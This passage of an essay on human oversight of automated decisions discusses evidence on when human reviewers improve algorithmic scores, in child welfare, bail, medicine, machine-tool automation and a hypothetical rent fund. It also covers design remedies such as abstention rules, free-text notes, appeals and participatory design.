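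The researchers then used statewide hospital records to look for signs of abuse and neglect. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. On an index that combined six kinds of visit, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, about a ninth of the gap between children who later entered care and those who did not.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or more of the children with high scores. The software summarised a family's history but had no information about the new allegation. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the summary talked more about what had changed in the family. They may also have considered whether a visit would help, which differs from how much danger a child is in. For example, a child at high risk whom a social worker already visits every week may gain little from another investigation.

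Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate rests on simulations, because letting software decide by itself would have been unlawful and impractical. The main result also needs some caution, because it only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.046) and the researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them.

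The experiment is nonetheless a problem for one of Green's recommendations. He argues that if software omits something essential to a decision, an agency should add it or stop using the software. The Colorado score omitted the allegation, but still seems to have protected children because the people making the decision had heard the allegation. The county does meet another of his demands, that agencies test whether people and software work well together before relying on the combination. He also wants the public to approve each system before an agency can use it.

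### Combinations of people and machines

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT, combined 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and each tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together.

On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The result depended most on whether the people or the AI performed better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together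 90 per cent. People who were better than the AI at classifying birds were apparently also better at judging when to rely on it.

This is a problem for oversight, because organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff. But most reviewers in such experiments see the same information as the system, whereas the Colorado teams had information that was not included in the score.

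Studies with language models fit the same pattern. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with only their usual reference sources scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial, some of the same researchers asked 92 doctors how they would treat patients. GPT-4 improved the doctors' answers, but only to about the level it reached alone.

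Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, advice from a language model on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three cases. These doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others.

The models in these studies are old. Stronger ones make fewer mistakes, so a reviewer who reads only what the model has read will have fewer chances to improve on it. The doctors could not examine or question anyone. A doctor on a ward can, and might notice something that the written case left out.

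### What useful reviewers have

A human reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if the system was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. This gets harder as the system improves. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and she corrects 60 per cent of its errors. She helps only if she overturns fewer than about 3.2 per cent of its correct decisions. If the system's error rate falls to 1 per cent and she still corrects 60 per cent of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. To stay below it, she needs a way to tell the system's errors from its correct decisions.

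A reviewer is most likely to restore judgement by having information the system lacks. The Allegheny workers had the call and the family's records, and the Colorado teams had the allegation. A caseworker at the rent fund who sees only the three answers on Mr Hale's form cannot discover that he is on dialysis. But extra information is not enough. All the bail judges had some, and most of them made worse decisions with it, because they also needed to know which facts mattered.

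The time available for review matters because somebody has to collect the information. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, but the score saved them some of the work of piecing together the family's history.

Feedback could teach reviewers which of their hunches to trust, though none of these studies tested it directly. Bail judges usually get feedback only on the defendants they release. A judge may hear that one of them committed a crime, but she never learns that someone she jailed would have come back to court. This one-sided feedback would encourage the overreaction that Angelova and her colleagues found in the weaker judges. Public pressure is a poor substitute for better feedback. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before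 an election, with little change in misconduct.

A reviewer needs the authority to change a decision in order to correct it, but this authority does not explain why some reviewers do better than others. The bail judges had complete authority and most used it badly, while the Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation and still declined a third of these investigations. Authority also helps only if the available options include what the reviewer wants to do.

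The law is firmest about a reviewer's authority to change a decision. Article 14 requires that reviewers can override a system, but it does not require an agency to give them facts that the system lacks or enough time to look for them. The rights to express a view under Article 22 and to make representations under the British Act may do more to supply those facts, provided someone reads the submissions, because the person affected often knows what the software missed.

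Human reviewers need time to exercise judgement, which requires enough staff. If an agency reviews 100,000 applications a year at three minutes each, it needs 5,000 hours, or about three full-time reviewers. At fifteen minutes each, long enough for a phone call, it needs about sixteen. With only three reviewers, the agency cannot make most of those calls, whatever formal powers the reviewers have.

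## Designing systems that leave room for judgement

A reviewer can use only the facts, time and options that a system's designers have left her. Some engineers tried to provide for human skill while still designing the machine. Their arguments began with metal-cutting machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machinists traditionally worked machine tools with cranks and levers, and judged the cut with their hands, ears and eyes. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) compares two methods that American engineers developed after the Second World War to automate this work.

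In record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape produced identical parts.

In numerical control, programmers turned the engineering drawing of a part into a mathematical description, then a path for the cutting tool, and finally hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. John Parsons, who made helicopter blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and MIT had a working machine three years later.

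A recording could include skill that the machinist could not put into words, whereas a program contained only what somebody had specified. Numerical control still won, and Noble accepts that there were practical reasons for this. Complex aircraft parts required movement along four or five axes, which record-playback could not handle. The military also spent at least 62 million dollars on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and the Air Force paid to put more than 100 of the machines in its suppliers' factories.

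These reasons explain what aircraft companies bought, but not why small workshops never got record-playback, which they could have used without programmers or computers. Noble argues that this was because managers wanted control over the work. General Electric's machinists had led the biggest strike in the company's history in 1946, shortly before its engineers began the project. After a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for something "that will do what we say, not what we do". Noble later asked two managers in Connecticut why their machinists could not write the simpler programs themselves. They said the machinists lacked the knowledge. When Noble pointed out that the machinists already used most of it, one manager admitted that the company did not want them to write programs.

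Such remarks show that some managers valued control, but they do not show how much control mattered compared with the Air Force's money. Record-playback was not obviously better for machinists either. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, used the record-playback lathe in his novel *Player Piano*, in which engineers record a master machinist and then no longer need him.

Numerical control also did not always deskill workers. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, wrote that he had never seen a workshop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. He thought Noble had generalised from the aerospace industry, and claimed that small workshops owned about 90 per cent of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied by citing a 1983 survey in which 60 per cent of the machines were in plants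 with more than 100 employees. Fallows admired Noble's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* finds that the industries most exposed to computer-controlled tools between 1970 and 2010 raised output per worker and employed fewer production workers. Too few manufacturers used record-playback to make the same comparison possible.

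### Extending a skill or replacing it

Howard Rosenbrock, a control theorist at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology, designed software for engineers. He gave up running his research centre in 1979 to study how automation affects society (IEEE Control Systems Society, *Howard Rosenbrock*). In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) describes the two paths Rosenbrock saw for computer-aided design. Programmers could accept the designer's skill and give her better tools for using it, or break her work into a sequence of simple choices that somebody with less training could make.

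Rosenbrock built software of the first kind. When an engineer was designing a controller for, say, a chemical plant, the computer did the calculations and produced displays from which she could judge how stable the design was, how fast it responded and how well it coped with disturbances. She decided whether the design was good enough, and if it wasn't, she could use the displays to see how she might improve it.

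Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist, gave an architects' program called HARNESS as an example of the second kind. Architects could arrange its stored building elements but not design new ones, which Cooley compared to using Lego. Some architects told a meeting of the British Computer Society that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work, because employers thought they had lost their skills. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a harm to architects that would not show up in a test of the buildings designed with the software.

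Cooley wanted machinists to program their tools by doing the work. A machinist would turn a crank or move a joystick and watch a simulated tool cut a part on a screen. The computer would convert these movements into instructions, so the machinist would not need a programming language. Cooley reported that large companies and funding bodies showed little enthusiasm for the idea, and he thought the reasons were political.

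He had met resistance before. In the 1970s he and his colleagues at Lucas Aerospace drew up the Lucas Plan, which proposed that the company make socially useful products instead of weapons. Nobody carried it out, as O'Neill, Stapleton and colleagues recount in *A Discourse on AI and Society*.

Cooley's next project did get built. The European Community gave nine partners in Britain, Denmark and West Germany 3.8 million pounds over three years to design a computerised factory around its workers' skills. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the results. The partners connected personal computers across the factory floor and used existing software where they could. Rolls-Royce tried out a group of lathes at its Leavesden plant, a factory near Portsmouth tried the approach on electrical connectors, and the University of Bremen demonstrated software for workers to schedule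 their own jobs. Another program let people draw a sketch by hand, discuss it and send it to the design office's computer.

The partners concluded that developing human skills could work better than total automation in some areas, but the CORDIS summary gives no figures for output, cost or quality. They expected to sell products based on the project during 1990. Wobbe (1996), in *Anthropocentric Production Systems are Socio-Technological Innovations*, reports that a few tools of this general kind reached the market, including a German package for programming machines on the shop floor. Wobbe, a European Commission official, favoured the approach but described its spread as slow and uneven, with most firms buying computers while keeping their old division of labour. He blamed rigid pay and status systems, shortages of skilled workers, and distrust between managers and staff, and warned that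 technology alone would not change how a factory worked.

### Operators left with the hardest moments

Some researchers on the European project used the word "restwork" for the tasks left to people after a company has automated everything it can. Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett (1988), in *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work*, criticised designers who left people with only these tasks. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why doing so is also dangerous.

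Bainbridge studied operators in places such as chemical plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they cannot automate. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. But people cannot keep watching for a rare event for much more than half an hour. Their skill also fades without practice, and they need to know what the plant has been doing before they can decide what to do next. An operator therefore takes control when something unusual has happened, with less practice and less knowledge of the situation than if she had been running the plant all day. The more reliable the system, the more training she may need, because she gets fewer chances to learn on the job.

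Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, if the rent fund's software handles the easy applications and sends the rest to caseworkers, each caseworker could also decide a few ordinary cases a week from scratch, without seeing the software's answer. She would keep a sense of what an ordinary case looks like, and the city could find out how often she and the software disagree.

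### Open text and a wider action set

When a system has no category for something important, the simplest remedy is a free-text box, but it makes a difference only if somebody must read it. The city could program its software to block a refusal until a caseworker has opened the applicant's note and recorded whether it changes the decision. If 40 notes in a month mention medical equipment at home, the city should probably add a question about it, since some applicants will not think to mention theirs.

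A better record doesn't help a caseworker if the software offers no suitable action. She might need to pay part of the rent, ask for a document, call the landlord, or refer the case to a colleague who knows about disability. The city could find the missing actions by asking caseworkers to record what they would have done if the software had let them.

Systems should have a "do not decide" option separate from "refer", because sometimes nobody has enough evidence to decide. Robodebt had no such option. Not deciding protects somebody accused of owing money, but it amounts to a refusal for a tenant facing eviction. Designers therefore need to specify what happens in the meantime, for instance that an existing benefit continues until somebody makes a decision.

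### Software that abstains when unsure

Caseworkers cannot give every application much time, so the software should refer to them the cases where their time is most useful. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for doing this in machines that read printed characters. The machine abstains when the risk of a wrong answer outweighs the effort of asking a person.

Suppose the rent fund's software estimates q, the probability that an experienced caseworker who knew all the facts would pay an applicant. Paying someone who should not get the money wastes 1,000 dollars. The city counts a wrongful refusal as a loss of 4,000, because the tenant may become homeless. A review costs 200 dollars and, for now, always produces the right answer. The expected costs are:

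- paying: (1 − q) × 1,000
- refusing: q × 4,000
- referring: 200.

The software chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. It pays when q is above 80 per cent, refuses when q is below 5 per cent, and refers everyone in between. For an applicant at 90 per cent, paying has an expected cost of 100 dollars, which is less than the 200 dollars a review costs. For an applicant at 50 per cent, paying would cost 500 dollars and refusing 2,000, so the software refers her. If reviewers also make mistakes that cost an average of 100 dollars a case, referring costs 300 dollars, and the software refers only applicants between 7.5 and 70 per cent.

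This rule can help even when the form lacks a category. Ms Ortiz and Mr Hale have the same record, and the caseworker would pay in 50 of the 128 situations that record covers. If those situations are equally common, q is about 39 per cent for both. The software cannot distinguish between them, but it refers both, and a telephone call will reveal that Hale is on dialysis.

Abstention does not help when the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence. One warning system identified the rising moon as a missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The city should therefore also review a random sample of the high-confidence decisions, which could be the same ordinary cases that keep its caseworkers in practice. The abstention rule also depends on a value judgement about the harm of a wrongful refusal. If the city valued that harm at only 1,000 dollars, the software would refuse everyone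 below 20 per cent without a review.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which included more than 100,000 women, tested software that allocates experts' time in a similar way. Two radiologists normally read every breast-screening X-ray in Sweden. In the trial, the software gave each X-ray a risk score, and only those with the highest score went to two radiologists. One radiologist read each of the others, so the software never cleared anybody by itself. Results published in 2025 showed that radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers than under the usual procedure. The software also marked suspicious areas on the X-rays, so the trial does not show how much of the gain came from the allocation. Results from January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common than usual.

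### s(LAW) and school places in Madrid

Abstaining software declines to decide a case when its answer would be too uncertain. A different approach suits cases in which the law allows several answers. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built s(LAW), a program that applies the fixed parts of a law and leaves the discretionary choices to officials. They demonstrated it on the admission rules for publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region.

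In their simplified version of the rules, a student gets a place if she meets one requirement from each of two lists and no exception applies. The first list includes belonging to a large family and receiving certain benefits. The second includes having a sibling at the school and living or working in its district. An exception applies to students from a non-bilingual school who want to join a bilingual section, who need an English certificate. The school may also add its own criterion, as long as it serves a proper purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

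An ordinary program would need somebody to decide in advance whether the school's extra criterion applies. The researchers instead wrote two rules that refer to each other. The criterion applies unless the school has declined to use it, and the school has declined to use it unless it applies. Two answers are consistent with these rules, one that applies the criterion and one that doesn't, and the program can produce both, with the reasons for each in ordinary language. It treats missing documents and vague legal terms the same way. One such term is force majeure, an unforeseeable event outside anyone's control, such as a storm that closes a school.

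The researchers tried the program on six example students, all of whom needed the English certificate.

| Student | Facts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, certificate | Place |
| 2 | Large family, sibling at the school, no certificate | No place |
| 3 | Large family, certificate, lives outside the district | Place if there is force majeure |
| 4 | Sibling at the school, benefits and certificate unconfirmed | Place if both are confirmed |
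| 5 | Foreign student who meets no ordinary requirement | Place if the school favours foreign students |
| 6 | Member of a particular ethnic group who meets no ordinary requirement | No place, because favouring the group would be racial discrimination |

For students 3, 4 and 5, the program identifies the question an official has to answer. A judge could later check the fixed part of the decision, including whether the family lived in the district, but could not overturn a choice between two lawful options just because she preferred the other.

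The program has limits that matter for discretion. In the example code, promoting diversity is the only proper purpose, so the program would not offer a school the option of favouring children in foster care until somebody added it. The researchers' summary of the results gives students 3, 4 and 5 a plain "yes", with the assumptions given only in the detailed explanations. A busy official who read only the summary might think the program had made the decision. The six examples show that the method can express a discretionary choice, but they do not show that schools would make better decisions with it.

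### Overrides and appeals

Caseworkers will use discretion only if using it does not count against them. The city could ask them for a one-sentence explanation whether they override the software or agree with it, exclude the time spent writing explanations from its productivity targets, and stop treating overrides as errors. It should still check how the overrides turn out, since most of the bail judges who overruled a risk score made worse predictions than the score did. A caseworker could learn from seeing which of her overrides kept people in their homes.

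The people affected want flexibility as well. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States about software for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law. The participants thought AI could apply rigid criteria but was largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They feared losing what the researchers called "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system. Negotiation favours people who are good at it, though. The cases were also hypothetical, and the workshops took place in 2019, before most people had used a language model.

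A formal appeal is fairer to people who negotiate badly, but it usually corrects only one decision. A tribunal ruled against Robodebt about 210 times without stopping the scheme. To correct similar decisions as well, an agency could require whoever decides an appeal to record whether the error came from a typing mistake, a missing fact or a bad rule. If the rule was bad, the agency would suspend it, search its records for everyone else affected, and either change the rule or defend it in public by a fixed date. If 20 tenants win appeals for the same reason and the software has refused 600 others on the same ground, the city can find all 600 in minutes. This would have been very hard when clerks kept their reasons in paper files.

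### Who sets the objective

Changing a rule may not help if the system has the wrong objective. In participatory design, the people who will use a system or be affected by its decisions help to design it. Rauner and colleagues thought that workers had to help define "human centred", but noticed that workers often disagreed. Landlords, tenants and taxpayers will disagree even more about a rent fund. Participation does not remove such conflicts, but it can reveal them before a programmer settles them without meaning to.

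How early people join a design project greatly affects what they can change. The social scientist Klein, who worked with engineers on human-centred manufacturing, found that many of their difficulties emerged as "problems of phasing". If tenants join after the city has decided to maximise evictions prevented per dollar, they can discuss how to measure evictions but not whether illness should count.

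In June 2025, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported on Amsterdam's attempt to build fair welfare software, a system called Smart Check that selected benefit applications for investigation. The city tested the system for bias, adjusted it and consulted a council that represented benefit recipients. Members of the council objected to using software to look for suspicious applicants at all, but the city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The adjusted system was biased against different groups than before and did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. The consultation was mostly useful for improving the system, but a city that also wants people's judgement on whether to use such a system must be prepared to drop the project if they object.

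### Delay, inconsistency and bias

All these measures take time. Suppose the rent fund's software refers 75 applications a week and caseworkers can review 60. The backlog grows by 15 a week and reaches 780 applications, or 13 weeks' work, after a year. Hale's landlord will evict him on Friday, so a careful review in three months is no better for him than a refusal. The city must hire more caseworkers, refer fewer people, or review urgent cases first. People with unusual circumstances will wait longest, because the software is least sure about them.

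Caseworkers will reach different decisions on similar cases, as the New York bail judges did. The city can measure this by occasionally giving the same application to two caseworkers. It can then write guidance on the points where they differ, although enough guidance would replace their judgement with a set of rules again.

Discretion also lets prejudice back into decisions. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants because the girls could sew were using the kind of open-ended knowledge that a free-text box collects. The city could hide names from reviewers and compare how often they make exceptions for different groups. These measures would not catch all prejudice, because caseworkers can guess a good deal about applicants from the way they write.

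### When to automate fully

Full automation is sensible for some decisions. Arias and colleagues give the example of a Spanish university lecturer who is entitled to have five completed years of service recognised. A computer can work this out from dates, and officials have no discretion. Full automation is also sensible when a person would have no time to help, as with a car's airbag, or when reviewers would see only the information the software has already used and would tend to make its answers worse.

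Full automation suits a decision when it depends on a few facts that the agency records reliably, the rules need little interpretation, and people can easily discover and reverse a mistake. A decision may not meet these conditions even if the law gives the agency no discretion. A Spanish council, for example, must grant a planning licence to anyone who meets the requirements, but deciding whether a building meets them can involve difficult interpretation.

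An agency can also automate only one of the possible outcomes. The rent fund could let its software approve clear cases immediately and require a person to make every refusal. Suppose 1,000 applicants a year have a q of about 3 per cent. Reviewing them all would cost 200,000 dollars and prevent about 30 wrongful refusals, which the city values at 120,000 dollars. By its own figures, the city should let the software refuse these applicants. If the people who run the fund think that is wrong, they should reconsider whether a wrongful refusal costs only 4,000 dollars.
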